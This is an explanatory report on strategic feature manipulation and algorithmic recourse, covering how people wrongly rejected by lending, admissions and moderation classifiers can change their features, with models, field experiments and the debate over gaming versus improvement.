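# Strategic feature manipulation as recourse against unfair automated decisions

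## Automated decisions, wrongful rejections and the ways to respond

Strategic feature manipulation means changing the information an automated decision system uses about a person, or about something they have made, to get a favorable decision without changing the underlying trait the system is meant to predict. Banks, employers, universities and social media platforms all use systems that can be manipulated this way. Most research treats such manipulation as an attack on the system, but it can also be the easiest way for someone who was wrongly rejected to get the decision reversed. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, focus on this second use, and two of their settings, lending and content moderation, are the standard examples.

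A woman with a steady job who pays her rent on time asks a bank for a car loan. She would repay it without trouble, but she has never borrowed before, so her credit file is almost empty. The bank's software scores an empty file much as it scores a bad one, so the bank refuses her.

An activist posts about racism on a social network. The post breaks none of the network's rules, but it names racial groups. The network's filter associates those words with abuse and hides the post from nearly everyone. According to Keswani and Celis, many studies report that this happens to Black activists.

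The bank and the network are the institutions in these stories, and their systems have the same parts. The recorded facts that a system reads, such as a credit history or the words of a post, are its features. The classifier is the rule that turns features into acceptance or rejection. Usually it computes a score, say an estimated probability of repayment, and accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, the threshold. What it tries to predict is the true label: whether the borrower would in fact repay, or whether the post in fact breaks the rules. A person whose true label merits acceptance is qualified. The borrower is qualified, so her refusal is a false negative, and so is the hiding of the acceptable post. A loan to someone who will default is a false positive, as is an abusive post that the filter lets through. (People who work on spam filters often use "positive" for a catch. Here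 it always means acceptance.)

### Why good systems reject qualified people

Some false negatives come from the threshold alone. Suppose a lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 80 percent of applicants with a score of 80 percent would repay. If the lender loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, it may sensibly set the threshold at 90 percent. It then rejects everyone in that group, including the 80 percent who would have repaid. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, define the institution's loss as a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives. Minimising that sum need not eliminate either kind of error.

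Real scores are worse than perfectly calibrated ones, partly because classifiers rely mostly on proxies, which are features that correlate with the true label without causing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. An admissions system that used this number could do well on average but would still underrate a bright child from a home without books.

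Records are also noisier for some people than for others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the anonymised files of 50 million American consumers from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default after a mortgage application. On a standard measure of predictive power, the score did 7 to 9 percent worse for minority or low-income applicants. A lender can see its false positives, the borrowers who default, but not its false negatives, the people it refused who would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at how rejected mortgage applicants did on their other debts, such as car loans. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the files themselves, such as fewer loans or a shorter credit history, explained about half of it.

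That was the position in 2021, with conventional credit data. Some lenders have since begun lending to part of this group by using other data. *Invisible Primes*, a study of a large US online lending platform that also considers education and employment, found that the platform approves 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. The "invisible primes" are people like the borrower above, with thin files and low scores but a low risk of default. They gained mainly from the extra data and much less from more sophisticated modelling, which is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's findings.

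Other records are wrong. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a US advocacy group, lists debts that identity thieves ran up, files that mix two people together, and living consumers marked as dead. It also cites an older study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, which found that one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit reports and one in twenty had a serious error.

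Wrongful rejections can also occur when a feature means different things in different groups. Hu and colleagues use the example of the SAT, an American college admissions test. Suppose a disadvantaged group's scores run low for reasons that have little to do with academic ability, so that the right cut-off would be 1100 for that group and 1200 for everyone else. If a college may not set cut-offs by group and chooses 1150 for everyone, it wrongly rejects disadvantaged applicants who scored between 1100 and 1150, and wrongly admits advantaged ones who scored between 1150 and 1200. This may not explain much of the trouble in lending, since separate models helped little there. It seems central in moderation, since the same word can be abuse from one writer and testimony from another.

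### Appeal, improve, manipulate or give up

A rejected person has four options, and they differ in what they alter and in who pays.

| Response | Features | True label | Decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Change only if the record was wrong | Same | May change | The person, in time and proof; the institution, in reviewing the case |
| Improve | Change | Changes for the better | Changes if the score reaches the threshold | Mostly the person |
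| Manipulate | Change | Same | Changes if the score reaches the threshold | The person; also the institution, if the person is unqualified |
| Give up | Same | Same | Same | The person, who goes without; the institution, if it has lost a good customer |

An appeal challenges the decision itself or the record behind it. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) give the example of someone whose file shows a default on a loan that they repaid on time and in full. That person needs the file corrected and doesn't need to change anything about themselves. US law requires credit bureaus to make a "reasonable investigation" of a disputed error, but the consumer has to start the process. According to *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, a guide from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), fixing an error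 generally means contacting both the credit bureau and the company that supplied the information.

This route seems to have narrowed lately. The news organisation ProPublica analysed federal complaint data and found that two of the three big bureaus, TransUnion and Experian, had sharply cut the share of complaints they resolve in the consumer's favour. TransUnion's rate began to plunge in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. ProPublica connects the change with the weakening of the CFPB, but a rise in groundless complaints could also explain it. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, and *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing its portal. If many of the new complaints are groundless, the falling rate of relief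 is not enough to conclude that genuine errors now go uncorrected. For the same reason, the number of complaints is not a reliable measure of the error rate.

None of this does much for the borrower with the almost empty file. Her file is accurate, so she has no error to dispute.

Improvement is the response that suits institutions best. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who pays off debt, which raises both their creditworthiness and their score. But improvement is an odd remedy for wrongful rejection, because the people wrongly rejected are already qualified. If their true label is simply qualified or unqualified, they have nothing left to improve, and any change they make to get accepted counts as manipulation by definition. Models that treat qualification as a probability leave a little more room for improvement, since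 someone who would very probably repay can become someone who almost certainly would.

So people who are wrongly rejected often have no option but manipulation. The borrower can open a credit card she doesn't need, spend a little on it and pay it off every month to build a credit history. The activist can respell a word or post the text as a screenshot. These changes take money or time, and in the usual models people make them only if acceptance is worth more to them than what they spend. Neither the borrower nor the activist has said anything false, but manipulation can also include misreporting, such as claiming an income one does not have. Unqualified people can do all of these things too, which harms the institution through defaults or through abuse that reaches its users.

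The last option is to give up. In the model of Chen and colleagues, people do nothing when the burden of every available change outweighs the benefit of acceptance. People who give up can lose much more than the loan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an applicant who needs the loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. The bank also loses a good customer and will probably never find out.

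### Two lines of research

The study of manipulation grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detection, where the person trying to fool the system really is an opponent. Hardt and colleagues generalized the problem and called it strategic classification. In their example, the number of books in an applicant's home counts towards admission, so parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books before the admissions round. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal.

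Their model is a game with two players. Jury, the institution, publishes a classifier $f$. Contestant, who starts with features $x$, sees $f$ and may change $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost. Jury's payoff is the probability that the final decision matches the true label of the *original* features,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\{h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\},$$

where $h$ gives the true label and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of people. Jury has to commit first, and so must choose $f$ with Contestant's best response in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. For one natural family of costs, in which the price of a move is the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point (the price of fifty extra books, say), Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy Jury could achieve. For costs in general they proved that even approximating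 the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist.

The aim was to protect the classifier's accuracy, so Jury's payoff leaves out Contestant's manipulation cost. If $f$ would reject a qualified person, but that person manipulates their features and is accepted, the payoff counts this as a correct decision. The model therefore allowed manipulation to remedy wrongful rejections from the start.

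In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli and colleagues (2018) pointed out that when institutions make their rules more cautious, honest people who deserve acceptance may face a higher bar. They introduced the term "social burden" for the effort or money this demands of qualified people on average. Hu and colleagues, working independently at the same time, asked what happens when the same change is harder for one group than for another. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) traces how the field's concern with fairness began with classification accuracy and has recently extended to people's ability to improve or obtain recourse.

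Algorithmic recourse began from the rejected person's side. US lenders must send anyone they refuse a notice of the principal reason, but the reason may be of no use to someone who wants to know what to do next. An earlier idea, the counterfactual explanation, tells the applicant which different features would have produced a different decision. It can name a feature that nobody can change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore asked whether a person can obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model at all, and at what price. For someone with features $x$ they look for the action $a$ that solves

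$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+a) = +1.$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only feasible changes. A person can't alter their age at will, for example, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. If the problem has a solution, it is the easiest feasible change that would get the person approved. If it has none, the lender has proof that no such change exists under its model. The method can also produce a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. In their invented example, one option is to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

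Strategic classification and algorithmic recourse are closer than their histories suggest. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) notes strong parallels in their formulations and attributes the differences to their intended uses. Both look for the easiest change of features that flips a decision. Strategic classification uses the answer to help the institution design a rule that withstands such changes, while recourse gives it to the applicant. But the recourse problem leaves out the true label, which in lending is whether the applicant would repay. A flipset can therefore list both paying down a debt, which may well make someone a safer borrower, and closing two credit cards, which may not.

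König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that recommending actions that change a prediction without improving the outcome it predicts means recommending that people fool the predictor. Avoiding such actions requires causal knowledge. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) had proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) model a lender that gives advice, observes applicants following it and then retrains its classifier on the results. They worry that advice that ignores causes will lead people to take steps such as opening dummy credit card accounts, which the retrained classifier will no longer reward.

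### What "recourse" and "manipulation" mean

The two literatures use the same terms with different meanings, which makes it easy to misjudge what a result covers. Chen and colleagues use "recourse" for a real change of features that also changes how likely the person is to be qualified, and "manipulation" only for a false report. König and colleagues also want recourse to improve the true label, but they count a real change that merely flips the prediction as gaming. Ustun and colleagues count any feasible change that flips the decision as recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use a still broader definition that includes appeals. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as something that is neither dishonest nor against the rules, and Keswani and Celis describe strategic manipulation as a form of recourse.

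Under the narrow senses, no term covers what the wrongly rejected borrower with the thin file does. She really opens the card, so she has not misreported, and she was always going to repay, so she has not improved. This report therefore uses the wider senses from here on. Recourse is any way a person can get an adverse decision reversed. Strategic manipulation is changing one's features to get accepted, without changing the true label, and the term does not imply dishonesty. Gaming is manipulation that gets an unqualified person accepted.

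## How a rejected person decides whether to change their features

In the usual models, a borrower with little credit history weighs what a car loan is worth to her against what it would take to change her features. This comparison is easy to do by hand, but it is harder to know whether real people make it, and make it correctly.

### The cheapest way to get accepted

Keswani and Celis write the utility of a person who starts with features $x$ and changes them to $x'$ as

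$$u = f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Here $f(x')$ is the decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of the change in money, time and trouble. Acceptance is worth 1, so a cost of 0.4 equals 40 percent of the loan's value to her. Changing nothing has a cost of 0. Her best response is the $x'$ that makes $u$ largest, which may be $x$ itself.

Suppose the classifier rejects a person with features $x$. If she stays at $x$, her utility is 0. If she changes her features but is still rejected, her utility is negative because she bears the cost of the change and gains nothing. If she moves to a point the classifier accepts, her utility is 1 minus the cost of the move, so she only needs to consider the accepted point with the lowest cost, $c^*$. She moves there if $c^* < 1$ and stays at $x$ otherwise. As long as longer moves cost more, that point lies on the classifier's boundary,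 so she goes no further.

Suppose a lender scores people from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone at 60 or above. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each additional point costs 0.04. A person at 50 needs ten points, which cost 0.4, so she gains 0.6 by moving to 60. Stopping at 55 would lose her 0.2, and continuing to 65 would cut her gain to 0.4. For a person at 30, reaching 60 would cost 1.2, more than acceptance is worth, so she doesn't move. The break-even distance is 25 points, so everyone who starts between 35 and 60 moves to 60, and everyone below 35 stays where they are. If the model is right, the lender should see a cluster of applicants at exactly 60 and none between 35 and 60.

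Setting the value of acceptance at 1 is only a convention. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) scores acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so acceptance is worth 2 and people change their features if the cost is below 2. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) changes the model more substantially by giving each person a budget as well as a reward. Someone may value a loan at many times the cost of qualifying for it and still not have the money up front. The basic model doesn't distinguish people who can't afford to change from people who don't think it's worth the cost, so its count of those who give up can include both.

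A person's utility doesn't depend directly on their true label, as Ghalme and colleagues also note. Suppose two applicants start at 50, one certain to repay and the other certain to default. They face the same threshold and the same cost, so both move to 60. The true label can matter indirectly, for instance if reliable payers can build up a record more easily than unreliable ones, but only through the cost $c$.

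### Rules that read several features

With more than one feature, the person also has to choose what to change. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts if the total reaches the threshold. Let $w_i$ be the weight on feature $i$, $k_i$ the cost of raising that feature by one unit, and $s$ the shortfall, meaning the distance between the person's total and the threshold. Closing the whole gap with feature $i$ takes $s/w_i$ units and costs

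$$\frac{s\,k_i}{w_i}.$$

The best feature to change is the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose a person's score is 3 points too low, and the two features they can change have weights of 2 and 1 and cost 0.5 and 0.1 per unit. Closing the gap with the first feature takes 1.5 units and costs 0.75, while closing it with the second takes 3 units and costs 0.3. Closing half the gap with each would cost 0.525, so the person changes only the second feature, even though the first counts for twice as much in the score.

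That answer depends on every unit costing the same as the one before, which is often unrealistic. A first credit card is easy to get and a fifth may not be. The usual way to model rising costs is to make them quadratic, so that changing feature $i$ by $d_i$ costs $k_i d_i^2$. Now the person works on a feature only until the next bit of score would come cheaper from another one. Ebrahimi and colleagues solve for the result:

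$$d_i = s \cdot \frac{w_i/k_i}{\sum_j w_j^2/k_j}.$$

With the same numbers as before, she raises the first feature by about 0.67 and the second by about 1.67, at a total cost of 0.5. Changing only the second feature would cost 0.9, and changing only the first would cost 1.125, which is more than acceptance is worth.

The shape of the cost function also affects who gives up. If the shortfall doubles to 6, the linear cost doubles to 0.6 and she goes ahead, but the quadratic cost quadruples to 2 and she doesn't. A theorem about how many people will manipulate their features can therefore depend heavily on a cost function that may have been chosen for convenience.

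### What people did when an app scored them

Some evidence about how hard it is to change features in practice comes from a field experiment in Nairobi. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an app that 1,557 Kenyan adults agreed to install on their smartphones. The researchers modelled it on "digital credit" apps, which decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. By one estimate, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending, so their app paid weekly rewards instead. It recorded more than a thousand features, such as the number of calls a person made and texts they received. The figures below come from the revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

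In some weeks participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour at a rate the researchers drew at random, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Participants had to opt in before they saw the week's offer, so an unattractive offer couldn't keep people out of that week's data.

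People changed their phone use when they were paid to. The effect of payment was statistically significant across all the behaviours together (p < 0.001), though the estimates for single behaviours are rough. Each additional cent per text raised the number of texts sent that week by about 24.5, while each additional cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

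The random pay rates also allow a test of the cost function. If costs are quadratic, doubling the pay should double the change people make. If costs are linear, people should change nothing until the pay exceeds the unit cost, and then change as much as they can. Björkegren and colleagues found roughly proportional responses, which favours quadratic costs, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

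The estimated costs are mostly what one would guess. Sending ten more texts in a week costs a person the equivalent of about 2 cents in money and bother. Making ten more calls costs about 24 cents, and receiving ten more costs about 55 cents because that requires other people's cooperation. Some behaviours hardly changed. The estimated cost of lengthening one's average call by a single second is about $15,000, which is best read as a sign that the payments had no visible effect on call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

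The experiment provides little evidence about the threshold, though, and did not test the pile at 60 or the empty stretch below it. The app's payments rose smoothly with the score, so every small change earned a little more, and participants had no boundary to stop at or gap too wide to cross. They were also better prepared than most loan applicants, because the researchers had used focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour and included a discussion of such methods when participants joined. The average payout was about the size of a typical digital loan, but participants did not have to repay it.

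Real lending and welfare rules do lead people to change their features or misreport them, however. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of a bigger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in a mobile account. The 2020 version of their paper describes a study in Indonesia, where a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, to look poorer.

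### Guessing at a hidden rule

So far the person has known exactly where the threshold is, but many lenders and platforms keep their rules secret, so a rejected applicant has to guess. The table shows what happens to the person at 50 if the true threshold is 60 and she acts on a firm belief about it that may be wrong.

| Believed threshold | What she does | Cost | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
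| 55 | Moves to 55 | 0.2 | Rejected | −0.2 |
| 60 | Moves to 60 | 0.4 | Accepted | 0.6 |
| 70 | Moves to 70 | 0.8 | Accepted | 0.2 |
| 80 | Stays at 50, since moving would cost 1.2 | 0 | Rejected | 0 |

Guessing five points too low leaves her 0.8 worse off than knowing the rule, while guessing ten points too high leaves her only 0.4 worse off. If she knows that she is unsure, she may do best to aim high. Suppose she thinks the boundary is equally likely to be 60 or 65. Moving to 60 uses up 0.4 of utility and gives her an even chance of acceptance, for an expected utility of 0.1. Moving to 65 uses up 0.6 but makes acceptance certain, for a utility of 0.4. She should therefore move to 65, even though half the time she will have moved five points further than she needed to. So secrecy can make people overshoot the boundary as well as fall short of it.

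In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the person sees the features of some other people, such as friends, and the decisions they received. She uses these cases to approximate the classifier, then best-responds to her approximation. Even a good approximation can serve her much worse than the real rule would.

Suppose everyone believes that the threshold is 59 when it is really 60. The two rules disagree only about people who score between 59 and 60, who may be very few. But everyone who starts between 35 and 59 moves to exactly 59 and is rejected by one point, when they would all have been accepted had they known the real threshold. People who manipulate their features gather at the boundary they believe in, so a small mistake about where it lies can affect many of them. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome changes in this way the "enlargement set", and prove that the classifier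 rejects them under secrecy although it would have accepted them had they known the rule. Some of these people are qualified. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy can disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer cases to learn from.

A person who missed by one point might try again. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models repeated attempts at a rule with a hidden fairness constraint, such as a requirement to accept equal shares of two groups. The applicant starts with a list of constraints the institution might be using and a probability for each. In every round she picks the change with the best expected result, sees the decision and updates the probabilities. The paper proves that her beliefs converge on the true constraint. It also proves that hiding the constraint raises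 manipulation costs for both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, because people make unnecessary changes or have to redo them. Convergence is much more useful to someone who can try every week than to someone who will apply for one mortgage.

The last phase of the Kenyan experiment directly tested the effect of keeping the formula secret. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for instance, high earners based on their phone use. All participants knew the target, but only some also saw the formula, in plain language, and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix gives a sample formula: a base payment of 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

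People who saw only the target tended to change their behavior in the wrong direction. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts than others. When told to act like a high earner, participants who didn't see the formula made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, while those who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but the pattern holds across all the targets. When the formula was hidden, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4 percent when it was disclosed. The 38.5 percent is lower than random changes would be expected to produce, presumably because participants had a mistaken idea of how rich people use their phones.

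A rejected borrower with a thin credit file might conclude that a lender wants to see no debt at all. If she then closes her only store card, she will make her file even thinner.

### Misjudging weights, costs and chances

People can also misread a rule they have been shown. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with 100 participants recruited online to match the US population in gender and education. Each participant had to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. They had ten hours to divide between improving a résumé and a cover letter and, in some versions, an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart showed the true weight of each item. The first four hours on any item earned 5 points each, the next four 2.5 points each and any further hours 1 point each, so the effort needed per point rose in steps, roughly like the quadratic costs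 above.

When the items had similar weights, most people found a best way to divide their hours: 21 of 27 with two items, and 14 of 25 with four. When the weights differed, only 5 of 24 did so with two items, and 1 of 24 with four. These participants typically spread their hours too evenly, giving the more important item an average of 2.1 hours too few in the two-item version and 4.1 too few in the four-item version. Of the 24 people who had four items with differing weights, 18 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted.

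Ebrahimi and colleagues explain much of this with a function that psychologists use to describe how people distort probabilities,

$$p(z) = e^{-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma = 1$ means no distortion and lower values mean more. They treat the weights, which add up to 1, as if they were probabilities, and estimate that $\gamma$ was at most 0.64 in the two-item version with unequal weights. At that value an item with 70 percent of the weight feels as if it had about 60 percent, which is enough to make a person take hours away from it.

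Other explanations seem just as plausible, including one the paper mentions, that people may simply dislike leaving an item untouched. The stakes were also low. The task took about five and a half minutes, participants earned $16 an hour, and no real application depended on the answer. Someone trying to get a mortgage would probably think for longer. Still, participants had a truthful chart of a very simple rule with two or four features. Real credit scores use many more, and their explanations are rarely so clear.

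A rejected person can know the decision rule and still misjudge the cost of changing their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues, who measured these costs in Kenya by paying people to change, also tried to estimate them by asking hypothetical questions. Their 2026 appendix compares the two methods for seven behaviours. The answers implied that sending more texts was about a hundred times as costly as the experiment had shown. They also implied that all seven behaviours were about equally hard to change, although in the experiment the hardest cost about a hundred times as much to change as the easiest. When the researchers asked 177 outsiders, from academics to online workers, to predict how participants would respond, the predictions implied costs that were too low, although they correlated well with the measured ones (0.75). Once participants were paid to send more texts, they evidently discovered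 that it was easy. A rejected applicant who relies on a first impression may never discover that a change is easy.

A person with correct beliefs may still not make the choice that the model predicts. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models the decision with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. The theory includes loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In the lending example, suppose for illustration that people feel costs twice as strongly as equal benefits. The person at 50 feels a cost of 0.8 and still moves. A person at 40 would have an actual cost of 0.8 and a net gain of 0.2, but feels a cost of 1.6 and gives up. The lowest starting score from which anyone moves rises from 35 to 47.5. Everyone between those scores would have gained by changing their features,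 and some of them are qualified.

The same paper argues that people exaggerate small chances, which can push them the other way. If a change gives someone a 5 percent chance of acceptance that feels like 15 percent, they may bear a cost of 0.1 for an expected benefit of 0.05. The paper also uses a reference point, the outcome against which a person measures gains and losses. In its example, applicants just below a threshold make small adjustments and those far below it don't bother. But the ordinary model predicts the same behavior, since the second group would face higher costs. Evidence for reference points would have to show that people with the same score and costs behave differently because they expected different results.

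Lv and colleagues take these tendencies from the psychological literature and work out what they imply for a classifier. How strong each tendency is among people trying to reverse a rejection is a separate question. It matters a good deal because loss aversion discourages people from changing their features, while exaggerated hopes encourage them to do so.

### Copying people who got in

The standard model also assumes that each person decides alone, considering only the classifier and their own costs. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for institutions that promise "individual fairness", meaning that similar people receive similar decisions. A rejected person then doesn't need to know the rule, because she can find someone who was accepted and make herself similar enough to them. Formally, her new features $x'$ must lie within some distance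 $\delta$ of an accepted person's features.

Her best response now depends on whom she knows. Suppose "similar" means within five points, and the person at 50 has a friend whom the lender accepted at 70. She moves to 65 at a cost of 0.6, although 0.4 would have been enough. If the only accepted person she knows scored 85, she would have to reach 80 at a cost of 1.2, so she gives up, even though she could easily have reached the real threshold. Lv and colleagues prove that no model in which each person responds only to the classifier can reproduce this kind of behaviour.

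Imitation works only if the institution keeps its promise to treat similar applicants similarly, and a sharp threshold breaks that promise. With a cut-off at 60, applicants at 59 and 61 are very similar but get opposite decisions. Someone who copies a friend at 62 but stops five points short will score 57 and still be rejected. The paper illustrates imitation with exams, credit and hiring. Because it simulates people copying their peers, it shows what would follow from imitation, not how common imitation is.

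People do sometimes work together, though. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to influence the app's surge pricing. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the credit bureau SCHUFA's secret score. Ghalme and colleagues cite this as a sign that secrecy leads people to study a rule rather than leave it alone. The volunteers were doing on a larger scale what the person at 50 does when she asks a friend, and with thousands of cases instead of one, they had a much better chance of finding the threshold.

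## When changing features corrects an error and when it games the rule

One applicant who is sure to repay and another who is sure to default both move from 50 to 60. The lender cannot tell them apart and accepts both, which corrects a false negative for the first and creates a false positive for the second.

### Sorting changes by the true label

Telling such cases apart requires knowing whether the person was qualified before the change and whether the change altered their true label. The table assumes that the classifier rejected the person before the change and accepts them after it.

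| Before the change | True label stays the same | True label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Correction: a false negative becomes a correct acceptance | Harm: for example, a borrower takes on debt to build a record and then can't carry it |
| Unqualified | Gaming: a correct rejection becomes a false positive | Improvement: the person becomes qualified, and acceptance is correct |

Correcting an error and gaming the rule are both strategic manipulation. The table leaves out the kind of change the person made because opening a credit card, for example, can belong in any of the four cells, depending on who does it.

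Everyday use of the word "gaming" is looser. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, define it as manipulating a system's inputs to get a better outcome than the system was designed to give. By this definition, the qualified borrower has gamed the lender's system if it is meant to find people whose untouched records score 60, but not if it is meant to find people who will repay. Sax and Wang also cite research showing that platforms routinely use the word to condemn what their users do. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork among British consultants who help websites rank higher in search results. Ziewitz found that even for them the boundary between good and bad optimisation is blurry and keeps shifting, and that staying on the right side of it is part of their work.

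Keswani and Celis see manipulation as a form of recourse. Their model allows feature changes that also change the true label, but they therefore concentrate on those that don't, which people use to reverse decisions they believe are wrong, as when an activist rewords an acceptable post. They argue that every group should have an equal opportunity to do this, since otherwise only majority groups will benefit.

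The argument is persuasive for qualified people, but the model doesn't assume that people are qualified. In Keswani and Celis's lending example, two people have equal means, and one gets a higher credit score by using a government cheque to pay down a card. This shows that a score can change without the risk changing, but not that either person would repay. The same equations describe an abuser who respells a slur, so a result about the cost of manipulation is about correcting errors only to the extent that the people manipulating their features are qualified.

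### Reversing one decision, or being able to reverse decisions

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish getting a single decision reversed from what they call enjoying recourse. A person enjoys recourse if they could get harmful decisions reversed in a range of possible situations, and know that they could. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who similarly distinguishes favour from friendship. A friend favours you now and would still do so if circumstances changed.

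On this view, recourse has value even for people who never use it, because it lets them make long-term plans without fearing that one bad decision will ruin them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also give a Kantian argument that human dignity depends on being able to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, which people can do only if they can find out what the rules require of them.

By this standard, a borrower who opens a card, waits a year and gets her loan has had one decision reversed. She has recourse only if she would also know what to change next time, have the means to change it and be able to rely on the rule not changing. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes several classes to reach the grade average that a computer science department requires, and finds a year later that the department has raised it. They propose that institutions honour the advice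 they give, either permanently or until a stated date, even if the rule changes for everyone else.

A later philosophical paper, *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argues that recourse means recommending actions rather than explaining decisions. It judges recommendations by the capability approach, which focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Advice that would reverse the decision would presumably fail that test if the person couldn't follow it.

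### The case for recommending only improvement

König and colleagues object to promises of this kind when the recommended action changes only the prediction. An institution that guarantees acceptance for such an action makes "a binding commitment to misclassification". If it guarantees nothing, people may spend money on changes that have no effect on the next version of the classifier. Recommending actions that improve the true label avoids both problems, because any accurate classifier will predict the improved label.

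Their main example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough can take cough drops, which changes the model's prediction but not the infection. Vaccination changes the real risk. The hospital could make its model ignore symptoms, but symptoms are good predictors of infection, so the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues therefore change the advice instead. Ordinary counterfactual methods look for the cheapest change that the classifier would accept. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, looks for the action $a$ that solves

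$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \bar\gamma.$$

Here $x$ is the person's current features, $Y^{\text{post}}$ is their true label after the action, and $do(a)$ means that they really carry it out, with all its knock-on effects. The required confidence $\bar\gamma$ might be 0.95. The classifier's decision doesn't appear in the problem at all. Acceptance follows separately, provided that the classifier recognises improvement when it happens. If an action brings the chance of being qualified to $\gamma$ and the classifier's threshold is $t$, König and colleagues prove that the chance of acceptance is at least

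$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, that is 90 percent.

They compared their improvement-focused method with two that aim only at acceptance: ordinary counterfactuals, and a causal version that accounts for how features affect each other. They used four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. On the three datasets with features that people could change without improving, the acceptance-focused methods almost never improved anyone's true label. In one of these, where an employer predicts programming skill, those methods recommended only that applicants tune their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for instance by adding more "commits" (saved changes). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

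The improvement-focused advice also held up better when the model changed. König and colleagues trained other models on the same data to about the same accuracy. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the acceptance-focused advice, but they accepted people who had improved about as often as the original model did. The improvement-focused advice was harder to follow, though, since earning a degree takes much more effort than adding commits.

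All of this assumes that the institution knows what causes what. König and colleagues acknowledge that institutions rarely do, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticizes much of the field for assuming it. That paper allows both manipulation and a chance of improvement in a single model, without first sorting features into causal and non-causal ones, so which changes count as manipulation depends partly on the classifier.

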